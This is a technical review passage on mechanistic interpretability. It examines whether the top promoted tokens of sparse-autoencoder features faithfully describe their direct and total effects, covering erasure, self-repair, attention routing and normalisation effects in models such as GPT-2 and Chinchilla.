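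Whether a feature's effect is direct or indirect can depend on the dictionary used to analyze the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer give a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them with features in layer 1 that write directly to later layers. Most of an early feature's effect would be indirect in the first graph and direct in the second, though the model is the same. The second graph is shorter and easier to read, but it hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. So a role found with one dictionary may not apply to a similar-looking SAE feature.

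### Effects that gradients and ablations miss

Gradient estimates can fail even without a replacement model. Suppose a feature raises "red" by 0.8 directly, and a later component removes whatever part of the increase exceeds 0.3. If the feature's activation changes slightly, the component's response cancels the direct effect, so the gradient is zero. Removing the whole feature would still lower "red" by 0.3. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues identified such cancellation in *AtP\** (2024) as a reason attribution patching overlooks important parts of a model. They repeat the backward pass, each time leaving out one later layer's contribution to the gradient, so that the effects no longer cancel.

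This problem matters most in a search through thousands of features, where any feature with an estimate near zero drops out early. Someone checking the label of a single feature can avoid the problem by ablating that feature and running the model.

Ablating features one at a time can miss their effect when any one of them is enough to produce it. Suppose two features each put 0.6 on axis 1, and a later component adds 3.0 to "stop" whenever that axis is above 0.5. Ablating either feature alone leaves "stop" unchanged, because the other keeps the axis above 0.5, but ablating both lowers "stop" by 3.0. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, raises this as a general problem with defining a cause by what changes when one removes it. Later layers can also compensate for an ablation, which hides a feature's effect in a similar way.

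One reply is to ablate groups of features as well as single ones, or to remove both features and put one back. Either test would work in this example, but there are far too many combinations to try them all, so one needs some idea of which features might back each other up. A shared token list could be a useful clue. Since another feature may compensate for the ablated one, a null result from a single ablation is weak evidence against a label, while a clear change is much stronger evidence that the feature matters on that input.

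### Small circuits that only look complete

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent challenge. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active components. Each component reads one direction and writes another, much like a feature, but the components and a small remainder add up to the original weights. The method can therefore describe attention layers as well as MLPs, without replacing them with a different kind of network.

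One method traces direct effects between components by computing how the activation of one responds to that of another, while blocking the gradient through every component in between. It then multiplies the result by how active the first component is and by a score for whether the model needs it on that input.

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that would keep this prediction with everything else removed, and found six. They form two routes that are easy to understand. One passes the information that a princess is female on to the next token, and the other responds to the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. With only these six components, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

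Removing everything else at once is a lenient test, because the removed parts may include some that would have made the answer less likely. Six parts can therefore seem to do the job better than the whole model, and look like an excellent explanation by the usual standard. Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for a set that would keep the prediction even when an adversary chose how much of each component outside it to remove. This set had 150 components, and the adversary still lowered the probability to 0.443, so even 150 didn't capture everything.

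The same problem occurs when the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". In the original model, removing a group of attention components in layer 1 lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In the pruned model with everything else switched off, removing them left the probability at about 1. Someone who tested only the pruned model would conclude that these components were irrelevant.

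The stricter test handles cancellation well. If two components cancel each other, removing just one changes the output, so both count as necessary. The test is less effective at finding backups. If either of two components is sufficient, a set that contains only one of them passes, so the test can miss the other.

Bushnaq and colleagues think their warning applies to much of the work on finding circuits. It applies fairly directly to the faithfulness score that Marks and colleagues used, because they also computed it by removing everything outside the circuit at once. It threatens the Dallas result less, because Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the full model and their main evidence is that its answer changed to "Sacramento". That experiment supports the claim that the Texas features matter, but it doesn't show that the diagram includes every feature that matters.

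#### Is the newer method more faithful?

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their components with transcoders trained on the same small model. When they trained each method in its usual way, their components predicted text better for a given number of active parts. The components no longer had a clear advantage when all methods were trained and tested on the same objectives, although transcoders were more likely to do well only on the objective used to train them.

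Their own decomposition is far from exact. With unneeded components removed to varying degrees, it predicts text only as well as the original model did after 8–27% of its training compute. An adversary searching for the most damaging removals can also still break it. Its output diverges from the original by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40.2 after 320. They argue that complete resistance may not be desirable, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that play no meaningful role, but they haven't settled how much resistance is enough.

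One of their experiments also partly supports reading directions through the unembedding. They took a component that is active at the start of emoticons, in the third of the model's four layers, and replaced its output with the direction that promotes the letter "o". The model became much more likely to write surprised faces, even though another layer came after the edit. They picked this example because the model has a few components devoted to emoticons. They suspect that the remaining layer caused some of the edit's unwanted side effects.

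Bushnaq and colleagues caution that an attribution graph records how strongly one part influenced another on a particular input. It doesn't give the function that connects them, so one can't use the graph alone to compute the model's output or predict what the same parts will do when the input changes.

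## Whether the top tokens represent the direct effect

The views differ on whether ten tokens can represent a feature's direct effect on the whole vocabulary, which in GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens. This question, one of three that divide them, doesn't depend on later layers. If the ten tokens misrepresent the rest, the list is a poor guide even to the direct path, and correcting it for later layers won't fix that.

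How much ten tokens matter depends on how likely they are. Let $w_t$ be the logit weight of token $t$ and $p_t$ its current probability. For a small change $a$ in the feature's activation, and leaving normalisation aside, the direct path moves the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of about

$$\frac{a^2}{2}\sum_t p_t\,(w_t-\bar w)^2, \qquad \bar w = \sum_t p_t w_t .$$

Suppose one feature has a logit weight of 3 on ten tokens with a combined probability of 0.001, and 0 on everything else. A second feature has a weight of 0.5 on thousands of tokens with a combined probability of 0.3, and 0 on the rest. The sums are about 0.009 and 0.053. The second feature changes the prediction almost six times as much, although no token on its page would stand out.

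### Four features from GPT-2 small

Feature 4467 resembles the second of these invented features. It is one of the layer 8 features in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, and its page gives no obvious clue to what it does. Bloom and Lin split its logit weights by whether the token begins with a space and found that the feature promotes tokens that don't. GPT-2 has about 17,000 such tokens, and many of them continue a word. The ten tokens on the page probably just score slightly higher than thousands of others, so it would be a mistake to look for a shared meaning among them.

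The top tokens for feature 89 are partly informative, but they make its effect look too narrow. They suggest that it promotes two-letter, all-capital tokens with a leading space. GPT-2 has 2,775 all-capital tokens, and the full distribution shows high weights on many kinds of them. The texts that activate the feature support the broader label, because the feature also seemed to improve the model's predictions when the next token was all-capital but outside the narrow group.

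A search for features that favour the 300 most common boys' names over the 300 most common girls' names found feature 2896. It scored well, but those names are not its most promoted tokens. Titles such as "Mr" and less common boys' names also have high weights, and the ten lowest weights are mostly on words related to women. Only differences between logits affect the model's predictions, so raising male words and lowering female ones are parts of the same effect, and a list of promoted tokens shows only the first part. The feature is also often active on punctuation after a male pronoun such as "he" or "his". One plausible reading is that it represents that the text is about a man, in which case "boys' names" would describe both its inputs and its outputs badly.

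Feature 18206 has the most convincing list of the four and is the hardest to interpret. It promotes girls' names, including "Nicole", "Louise" and "Lynn", which were not among the 300 in the search. But it is also active on girls' names, most strongly on the second half of a name that the tokenizer has split. For example, "Carole" is split into " Car" and "ole", and the feature is active on that "ole" but not on "ole" by itself. One girl's name doesn't usually follow another, so it would be odd if the feature's role were to predict one. Bloom and Lin suspect that the feature is partly present in the tokens for names from the start, and that the model adds it when it reassembles a name from pieces. Like Gemma-2, GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the list may show only what the feature detects.

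### Scoring a whole set of tokens

Bloom and Lin found most of these patterns with token set enrichment analysis, which uses the rank of every token in the vocabulary to test whether a feature favours a given set of tokens. They adapted it from a method biologists use to check whether a group of related genes is unusually active.

The method ranks all tokens from highest to lowest logit weight, then goes down the ranking keeping a running sum that rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. In the simplest version, with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a set of $n$ tokens, each token in the set adds $1/n$ and every other token subtracts $1/(V-n)$, so the sum ends at zero. The score is the sum's largest deviation from zero.

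In a vocabulary of ten tokens, if the three tokens in a set rank first, second and fourth, the running sum rises to 0.67, falls to 0.52 and peaks at 0.86. If they rank third, sixth and ninth, its furthest point from zero is −0.29. A feature like 4467 would score high on the set of tokens without a space even if none of them stood out individually.

#### What the choice of sets decides

Someone has to choose the token sets in advance. Bloom and Lin used five sets defined by spelling (such as tokens that are all digits), one for each of four verb forms, and the two lists of names. A feature that promotes chemical elements would have matched none of these, so it would have seemed to promote nothing in particular.

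Badly made token sets also cause errors. Feature 5382 got the highest score, for the set of verbs ending in "-ing". The automatic tagger that produced this set had also included " Viking", "Ring" and "String", which the feature did not promote, so the feature distinguished "-ing" verbs from other tokens more accurately than the set did.

Sets can also overlap. Feature 18006 scored high on both past-tense verbs and past participles, which are identical for most English verbs. To find out which it promotes, one would have to compare the two forms only for verbs where they differ, such as "began" and "begun" or "saw" and "seen". Bloom and Lin pointed this out but didn't pursue it. Feature 2896 has a related problem, since any feature that promotes male words in general will score high on a set of boys' names.

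#### The missing significance test

You can't tell much from a high score without knowing how high scores get by chance. The usual procedure is to compute a p-value for each score and then limit the false discovery rate across all tests. Bloom and Lin skipped both steps, which they considered premature, and labeled the three highest-scoring features for each set. They tested the 5,000 features with the most skewed distributions against eleven sets, for a total of 55,000 tests. About 2,750 of those would pass a 5% threshold by chance alone.

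Shuffling the tokens at random would give a null distribution that is too easy to exceed, because the rows of the unembedding are not independent. If the rows for tokens with a leading space share a component, nearly any direction will raise or lower those tokens' logits together. That would also explain why some sets of tokens scored higher than others across features. A better test would compare each feature with random directions passed through the same unembedding.

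The enrichment scores are therefore good for finding candidates, such as the four features above, but they don't measure how often a feature's top ten tokens are misleading.

### What the unembedding contributes to a list

A logit weight is a dot product, so it depends on the length of the token's row as well as on its direction:

$$w_t = e_t \cdot d = \lVert e_t\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\cos\theta_t ,$$

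where $e_t$ is the row for token $t$ and $\theta_t$ is the angle between the row and the decoder direction. A token with a long row can reach the top of a list without pointing very closely in the feature's direction.

#### Long rows and rare tokens

In GPT-2 small, the long rows of the unembedding matrix tend to belong to tokens the model almost never predicts. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares each row's length with the fixed amount that the bias in the final layer normalisation adds to that token's logit. The longer the row, the more negative this amount tends to be. Many of the longest rows belong to rare tokens, including some "glitch tokens", tokenizer oddities that hardly occur in the training data. Rumbelow and Watkins listed 141 glitch tokens in 2023. One of them, "soDeliveryDate", is also among the tokens with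 the highest logit weights for feature 4209, the GPT-2 feature whose corrected list is about forests. Some of the apparent nonsense on that feature's page may therefore come from the unembedding rather than the feature.

Barely trained tokens can also appear on a list together. Each training step lowers the logits of all the incorrect tokens by moving their unembedding rows away from the current final vector. Tokens that are never correct are only moved in this way, so their rows should end up pointing in similar directions. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) uses this similarity to detect undertrained tokens. A feature with a component in their shared direction will promote many of them. The resulting list could pass an embedding similarity test like Liu and Deng's, although their spelling test would probably reject it.

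A possible remedy is to rescale all rows to the same length. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* tests this on the subspaces that GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads read from and write to. A row's original length had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of its projection onto a subspace before rescaling, and −0.39 after. Subtracting the mean row before rescaling gave −0.15. This evidence is indirect for SAE features because a projection has only a size. A logit weight also has a sign, so a long row can land at either end of a feature's list.

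#### How centring and rescaling change the order

The mean row matters because the rows of GPT-2's unembedding all point partly in the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.518 to the mean row. Subtracting the mean (centring) reduces every token's logit weight by the same amount, $\bar e \cdot d$, so it changes neither the order of the list nor any probability. But the shared component contributes to each row's length, so centring before rescaling gives a different result from rescaling alone.

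This example uses three tokens in a two-dimensional residual stream. The feature's decoder direction is $(1, 0)$, and the mean row of the whole vocabulary is $(1, 3)$.

| Token | Row | Logit weight | Centred | Rescaled | Centred, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a glitch token | (5, 15) | 5 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| "forest" | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| "tree" | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

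The glitch token comes first in the ordinary list and remains first after centring. Rescaling alone moves it to last place and puts "tree" first. Centring before rescaling puts "forest" first.

Only the first two columns of scores rank tokens by direct effect, because the model multiplies by the original rows. The rescaled columns rank tokens by how closely their rows point in the feature's direction, which may make a more readable label but doesn't describe changes in logits. The glitch token's logit does rise the most, but if the token's probability is one in a billion, a logit increase of 5 raises that probability only to about 1.5 in ten million. It is safer to keep the original weights and set aside tokens that the model almost never predicts.

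#### One matrix for reading and writing

In feature 18206, for example, a shared matrix makes it hard to tell whether the feature detects a word or promotes it. For comparison, Liu and Deng make a second list for each feature by multiplying its encoder direction by the input embeddings. This list contains the tokens that should activate the feature.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, input lists are very often coherent in the first layers, while output lists there almost never are. Input lists are almost never coherent after the first third of the network, and around layer 11 fewer than 1% of features have a coherent list of either kind. In the Gemma-2 models, the two kinds of list are coherent at nearly the same rate in each layer.

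The early Llama features thus recognise words without promoting them. If a feature's input and output lists match in a model that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the output list still correctly describes the direct path, but it adds little evidence about the feature's role.

#### Scores without a context

The scores in some lists also overstate how strongly a feature promotes its top tokens. Normalising each decoder direction alone, as Liu and Deng do, inflates the scores. For example, a feature at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B has top tokens such as "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled", with scores from 75.57 for the first token to 65.01 for the tenth. But when Liu and Deng ablated coherent features at layers 25 and 30, the top token's logit changed by a median of only 1.2 and 2.1, respectively.

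The inflation affects any measure that applies a softmax to the scores, including Liu and Deng's concentration test. With a gap of 10.56, the softmax gives the first token about 39,000 times the weight of the tenth. If the feature contributed 2 logits to the first token in a real text, it would contribute 1.72 to the tenth, and the ratio of their weights would be about 1.3. Liu and Deng found that without the normalisation step, the scores of almost all features looked close to evenly spread. Whether a list looks sharply peaked therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, which only an activation from a real text can determine.

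#### Unequal gains

The unembedding also amplifies some directions of the residual stream much more than others. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, report that the most amplified direction in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, has 79.4 times the gain of the least amplified one. If a decoder direction of length 1 had a component of 0.1 along the most amplified direction and 0.995 along the least amplified, the first component would contribute about eight times as much to the logits as the second. The token list would largely be determined by 1% of the decoder direction's squared length. Later layers read the stream through other weights and might respond mainly to the remaining 99%.

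Xiao and Wilson, however, study how these gains change what an SAE learns when it trains on logits. Removing the gains raised the recovery of known features from 0.506 to 0.913 in one synthetic setting but made recovery worse in another. The SAEs behind most feature pages train on internal activations, which the unembedding's gains have not yet affected. The October 2026 results therefore provide little evidence about whether the top tokens represent the direct effect.

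### Splitting tokens into shared parts

Tokens are awkward units for describing a direction, even with a well-behaved unembedding. "Bug" has a single row, so a high weight on it doesn't distinguish insects from software faults. Synonyms and translations have separate rows, so one idea can take up several places on the list.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, address this by training an SAE on the rows of the unembedding instead of on activations. They subtract the mean row, scale each result to length 1, and have the SAE rebuild it from at most 256 directions, which they call readout features. After restoring the original length, the row for token $A$ is

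$$e_A = \mu + \sum_i c_{A,i}\,u_i + r_A ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean row, $u_i$ is the direction of readout feature $i$, $c_{A,i}$ is how much of it the row contains, and $r_A$ is what the SAE failed to rebuild. For a normalised vector $h$, the difference between the logits of two tokens is then

$$h\cdot(e_A-e_B)=\sum_i (c_{A,i}-c_{B,i})\,(h\cdot u_i)+h\cdot(r_A-r_B).$$

The mean row cancels, and the remaining terms add up exactly to the original difference.

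In Qwen3.5-2B, after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The readout features contribute 20.43 of this and the residual −0.06. Readout features for software defects make the largest contributions. In a sentence about insects, insect-related readout features contribute more to the score for "bug".

To check that this held beyond a few examples, He and colleagues used a benchmark of ambiguous words. They picked eight readout features for each sense from training sentences and used them to identify the sense in new ones. Balanced accuracy was 89.9% in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 40.8% when they picked the features using shuffled labels. The sense is present in the vector that the model scores, but can't be seen from a token's score alone.

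#### How accurate the split is

Training an SAE on unembedding rows doesn't always work. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports finding no meaningful features without whitening the rows, which evens out how much they vary in different directions. But He and colleagues centre and rescale the rows without whitening them, and the word-sense test suggests that this can be enough.

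The readout features gave the right sign, with an error below half the true value, for 71.6–81.2% of logit differences in six models. The best simpler method scored 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points lower. Small differences were harder to get right. Across five Qwen and Gemma models, the features alone gave the right sign for 82.4% of comparisons between the model's top token and its runner-up.

A reconstruction can capture most of the variance in the unembedding's rows and still change the model's predictions. When He and colleagues replaced the whole unembedding of Gemma-4-E2B with a reconstruction that captured 83% of the variance in its rows, the top token stayed the same in only 33% of cases. A smaller dictionary captured 71% of the variance but preserved the top token in 62% of cases.

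#### Different tokens from the same parts

Corrected readings can also depend on the language of the text used to fit the lens. Earlier checks compared lenses fitted on similar text. He et al. instead fitted one Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-9B on English text and another on Chinese. The two lenses disagreed on the top token for 51–80% of prompts, depending on the layer, when applied to the same activations. In Ministral-3-8B, the figure was 64–100%, compared with 1–10% for lenses fitted on different texts in the same language.

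Some of these disagreements are only translations. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, one lens gave "London" and the other gave the Chinese word for London, and the same readout feature contributed most to both. But when the top tokens differed, the same readout feature contributed most in only 44% of cases in Qwen and about 60% in Ministral, so translation explains only some of the difference. The top of a corrected list therefore partly reflects the language of the texts used for the correction.

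#### Using it on an SAE feature

He and colleagues apply their method to whole activations, but the algebra also holds with a decoder direction $d$ in place of $h$. One could then ask whether the weight a feature gives "bug" comes from the software sense or the insect sense. The answer is unlikely to be short, because in the six models it took a median of 65 to 107 readout features to account for 80% of the contributions to a score, measured by absolute size. Another training run can also divide the same score differently. On Qwen3.5-2B, a newly trained dictionary recovered 72–75% of the related tokens that two others had agreed on, so a group of tokens is a more dependable label than any single readout feature.

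## Whether the direct effect matches the total effect

A list of ten promoted tokens can summarise a feature's direct effect perfectly and still misdescribe the feature, because later components can respond to its output. Researchers have documented four ways these responses make the total effect differ from the direct effect.

| Mechanism | What happens | What the main evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
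| Erasure | Later components remove what an earlier one wrote | Attention heads |
| Self-repair | Later components make up for something an experimenter has ablated | Whole layers |
| Routing | The feature changes where later attention heads attend | SAE features |
| Rescaling | The final vector changes size, and normalisation divides every logit by that size | Neurons and a few SAE features |

SAE features write to the same residual stream as heads, neurons and layers, so all four things can happen to them too. But evidence about a head or a layer doesn't show how often these things happen to SAE features.

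### Erasure

Elhage and colleagues had only hints that trained models erase information from the residual stream. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, traced a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer research model. It involves L0H2, an attention head in the first layer (layers are numbered from 0).

They tracked how much of the head's output remained in the residual stream at later points. If $b$ is the head's output and $a$ is the stream at some point, the projection ratio is

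$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the stream contains all of the head's output, and 0 means nothing is left along the direction of that output. For L0H2, the ratio rises to about 1 when the head writes, stays there through layer 1, and drops to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they cancel a median of 91% of its output. The eraser in the toy model with "red" and "stop" removed 90%, so its strength was realistic.

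The six heads might have written in that direction for reasons unrelated to L0H2. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from these heads' value inputs, leaving everything else unchanged, including their attention patterns. The projection ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in this layer depends on the heads reading L0H2's output. The ratio still fell after layer 2, so later components seem to erase some of the output too.

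The same experiment isolates the erasing part of the six heads' output, which is their normal output minus their output when they can't read L0H2. Janiak and colleagues multiplied this difference by the unembedding to get its effect on the gap between the logits of the model's two most likely next tokens. They then compared this with L0H2's own direct effect on the same gap. The two effects had a correlation of −0.70, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.61. For every logit that L0H2 seems to add to the gap, the erasing heads remove 0.61 on average.

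This figure is lower than the 91% because the two measure different things. The projection ratio counts only what the erasing heads write along the direction of L0H2's output. Those heads may also respond to that output by writing in other directions, which would change the logits too.

Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which L0H2's direct effect would be misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's first choice is "bottom" and its second is "top". L0H2's direct effect favours "bottom" over "top", which misleadingly suggests that the head helps the model find the opposite of "top". They replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its direct effect hardly changed. The same held for three other prompts, for which the model's first choices are "State", "Church" and the double underscore of Python code. Other heads with large direct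 effects on these prompts had their direct effects change greatly under the same replacement.

They conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to these four predictions. The test shows only that its contribution doesn't depend on the prompt. A constant contribution towards "bottom" would still raise that logit unless something erased it, and the test didn't measure the model's logits with the head removed. The evidence for erasure therefore comes from the projection ratios and the experiment on the six heads.

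L0H2 is also an imperfect stand-in for an SAE feature because its output is constant. An SAE can store anything constant in its decoder bias, so a push like this one needn't appear in any feature's token list. Features are active only on some texts, and later heads may not erase them as thoroughly. Even if they do, the features can still matter, because L0H2's output is present in full through layer 1, where other components can use it, and a feature could likewise have all its effect before it is erased. Its token list would then describe a contribution that mostly never reaches the output.

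### Self-repair

Ablation is the usual way to measure a total effect, but it can cause a response that doesn't occur in the intact model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They worked with whole attention and MLP layers, which are much larger than features.

They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's effect on the logit of the model's top token in two ways. For the direct effect, they multiplied the layer's output by the unembedding and kept the size of the final vector fixed. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and ran the rest of the model.

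For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This is surprising because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information, so the total effect would be expected to be at least as large. The two measures were also poorly correlated except late in the network.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared every later layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the top token, which they call the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers often lower the top token's logit in the intact model, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits.

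The response of the attention layers is self-repair, while that of the MLPs is erasure that stops when there is less to erase. They are easy to confuse, because either can produce the same total effect. Suppose a component directly adds 2 logits to a token, and later components restore 70% of that after its ablation:

| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| The component's direct effect | 2.0 | 2.0 |
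| Later components' contribution in the intact model | −1.4 | 0 |
| Their contribution after the ablation | 0 | 1.4 |
| Combined contribution, before and after | 0.6, then 0 | 2.0, then 1.4 |
| Total effect | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With erasure, the component raises the token's logit by only 0.6 in the intact model, so a direct effect of 2 overstates its role. With self-repair, the component supplies all 2 logits, but something else would supply 1.4 of them if it were missing, so the direct effect describes what the component does on ordinary text better than the ablation does. Both cases give the same total effect, so distinguishing them also requires looking at what the later components contribute before the ablation.

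In Chinchilla 7B, the balance between the two responses depends on depth. Changes in the attention layers play a considerably larger part after early-layer ablations than after later ones. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response comes from MLPs that erase less, and a linear fit to the size of the direct effect explains 92% of the variance in the response.

The distinction also matters for corrected readings. Methods based on derivatives, such as Query Lens and the Jacobian lens, can account for erasure that grows in proportion to the feature, but they would miss a backup that starts only once the feature is nearly gone.

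An earlier explanation for backup behaviour was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope without them. This Chinchilla model self-repairs despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would favour networks with backups, but they didn't test this.

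They also left open whether self-repair occurs for features. A single SAE feature is usually a much smaller part of the residual stream than the output of a whole attention layer, so ablating it may trigger less self-repair. The 70% figure comes from factual recall and from the model's top token, which late MLPs tend to push down. It doesn't cover tokens that the model already considers unlikely.

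### Unexplained gaps in Chinchilla 70B

The direct and total effects of single heads and MLP layers can also differ for unknown reasons. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D.

They measured each component's direct effect on the correct letter, relative to its average effect on all four letters. Of the model's 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. They also measured the total effect of each of the 45. To do this, they took the component's output from one question, inserted it into a run on another question with a different answer, and recorded how much the first question's correct letter gained.

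The total effects followed the direct effects only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had significantly smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues write that they have no satisfying explanation. Later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, but the researchers didn't test this. Mixing activations from two prompts, or holding the normalisation fixed when computing the direct effect, could also have distorted the comparison.

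The shortfall is larger than the difference between the two numbers. Scores are measured relative to the average of all four letters, so a component that adds $d$ to the correct letter adds $-d/3$ on average to each of the other three. Inserting the component's output from another question changes its contribution to that question's correct letter from about $-d/3$ to $d$. If only the direct path mattered, the total effect would be about $4d/3$, a third more than the direct effect.

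One head in layer 24 had a total effect far above its direct effect. This head moves information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. Later heads use that information to find the matching letter and copy it to the output. Most of the head's effect comes through these later heads, so a list of the tokens it directly promotes would not show its main role.

Inserting the outputs of all 45 components together recovered almost all of the model's performance. Direct effects thus identified the components that deliver the answer, but they were a poor guide to how much each one matters. They also can't reliably identify components that work mainly through other components. The layer 24 head was on the list only because it also happened to have a noticeable direct effect.

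### Routing

An attention head computes how much to attend to each earlier position by comparing the current position's query vector with that earlier position's key vector. A feature can alter the query, which changes how much its position attends to earlier ones, or the key, which changes how much later positions attend to its own.

In Liu and Deng's analysis, every SAE feature has a query and a key in each head of the next attention layer. They get these by normalising the decoder direction $d_i$ to $\tilde d_i$ and multiplying it by the head's query and key weights. The score between feature $i$ as a query and feature $j$ as a key is

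$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q\,\tilde d_i)\cdot(W_K\,\tilde d_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of these vectors. A softmax over all keys turns the scores into simulated shares of attention. Liu and Deng call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten other features. It is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

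#### What ablating these features changed

To check whether these weights matter in practice, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 such features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each with a control feature that met neither criterion in any head, using the same matching method as in their token experiment.

| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | KL divergence between the attention distributions before and after | Change in the average attention from later positions |
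| Median for specialists and hubs, by layer | 0.010 to 0.246 | 0.0001 to 0.0029 |
| Median for controls, by layer | 0.00004 to 0.0017 | 0.00001 to 0.0002 |
| Median ratio within pairs, by layer | 43 to 2,161 | 9 to 37 |
| Pairs in which the control had the smaller effect | 93–100% | 88–98% |

The ratios are large partly because the controls had almost no effect. In absolute terms, if a head split its attention equally between two positions, a KL divergence of 0.03, typical in the middle of Gemma-2-9B, would correspond to a shift from 50:50 to about 62:38. The largest median, 0.246, would correspond to a shift to about 81:19.

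The changes for key hubs look tiny because they are averages over all later positions, typically 50 to 80 of them. With 60 later positions, an average drop of 0.001 could mean that one position moves 6% of its attention elsewhere, or that every position moves 0.1%.

As in Liu and Deng's test of coherent token lists, part of the gap follows from the design. They selected each feature for its strong weights in one head and then measured attention in that head, while the controls had weak weights in every head. The experiment still shows that the weights predict real changes in attention. This wasn't guaranteed, because the calculation ignores everything else in the residual stream.

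A feature's direct effect doesn't show how the feature affects the output by changing where an attention head attends. If the head shifts its attention between two positions that hold the same information for it, nothing changes downstream. If the information differs, the effect on the next token depends on what the text contains at those positions.

#### Why no token list would reveal the role

A decoder direction can have a large product with $W_Q$ or $W_K$ and a negligible one with the unembedding. A key hub also influences later positions, which the direct path doesn't reach, so even an accurate list of the tokens it promotes would omit this influence.

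A feature can have a coherent list of promoted tokens and also a routing role. In the Gemma-2 models, features with coherent lists tend to have lower attention scores than the rest, but the two groups overlap a great deal. The difference is clearest among the features with the highest scores. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, features that recognise particular input tokens can have higher attention scores than other features, although almost none of the lists in those layers are coherent.

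It is hard to say how common routing roles are. By Liu and Deng's criterion, 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists, compared with 40% in Gemma-2-2B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Key hubs are rarer, at 6%, 3% and 1% respectively. But in the simulation, each query can attend to any feature in the dictionary, whereas only a few hundred may be active in a real text. A feature that rarely appears together with its top ten keys would therefore count as a specialist without acting as one.

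### Rescaling

Even when no layers follow a feature, it can change the output through final normalisation in ways its logit weights don't capture. If the feature makes the residual stream larger, normalisation shrinks what the rest of the stream contributes to each logit.

Suppose the top token leads its only rival by 5 logits. If something raises the norm of the final vector by a quarter and changes nothing else, the lead falls to $5/1.25 = 4$. The top token's odds fall from $e^5 \approx 148$ to $e^4 \approx 55$, and its probability from 99.3% to 98.2%. The model becomes less confident, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

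To affect the logits only through the final normalization, a component has to make a large contribution in a direction that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. For example, increasing the residual stream's norm by 25% takes a perpendicular contribution three quarters as long as the rest of the stream, since $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$.

#### Entropy neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that work this way in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. These neurons have unusually large output weights but very little effect on the relative sizes of the logits. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons because they seemed to affect the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how spread out its predictions are.

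The singular values of the unembedding explain this. They measure how much the unembedding scales its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. GPT-2 small has 768 such directions, and the values drop to nearly zero for roughly the last dozen. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those last directions.

Stolfo and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by setting a neuron's activation to its average and measuring how much the model's loss changed. They measured this first with normalisation working as usual, which gives the total effect, and then with its denominator frozen, which leaves only the direct effect that logit weights describe. The two effects didn't differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was substantially larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

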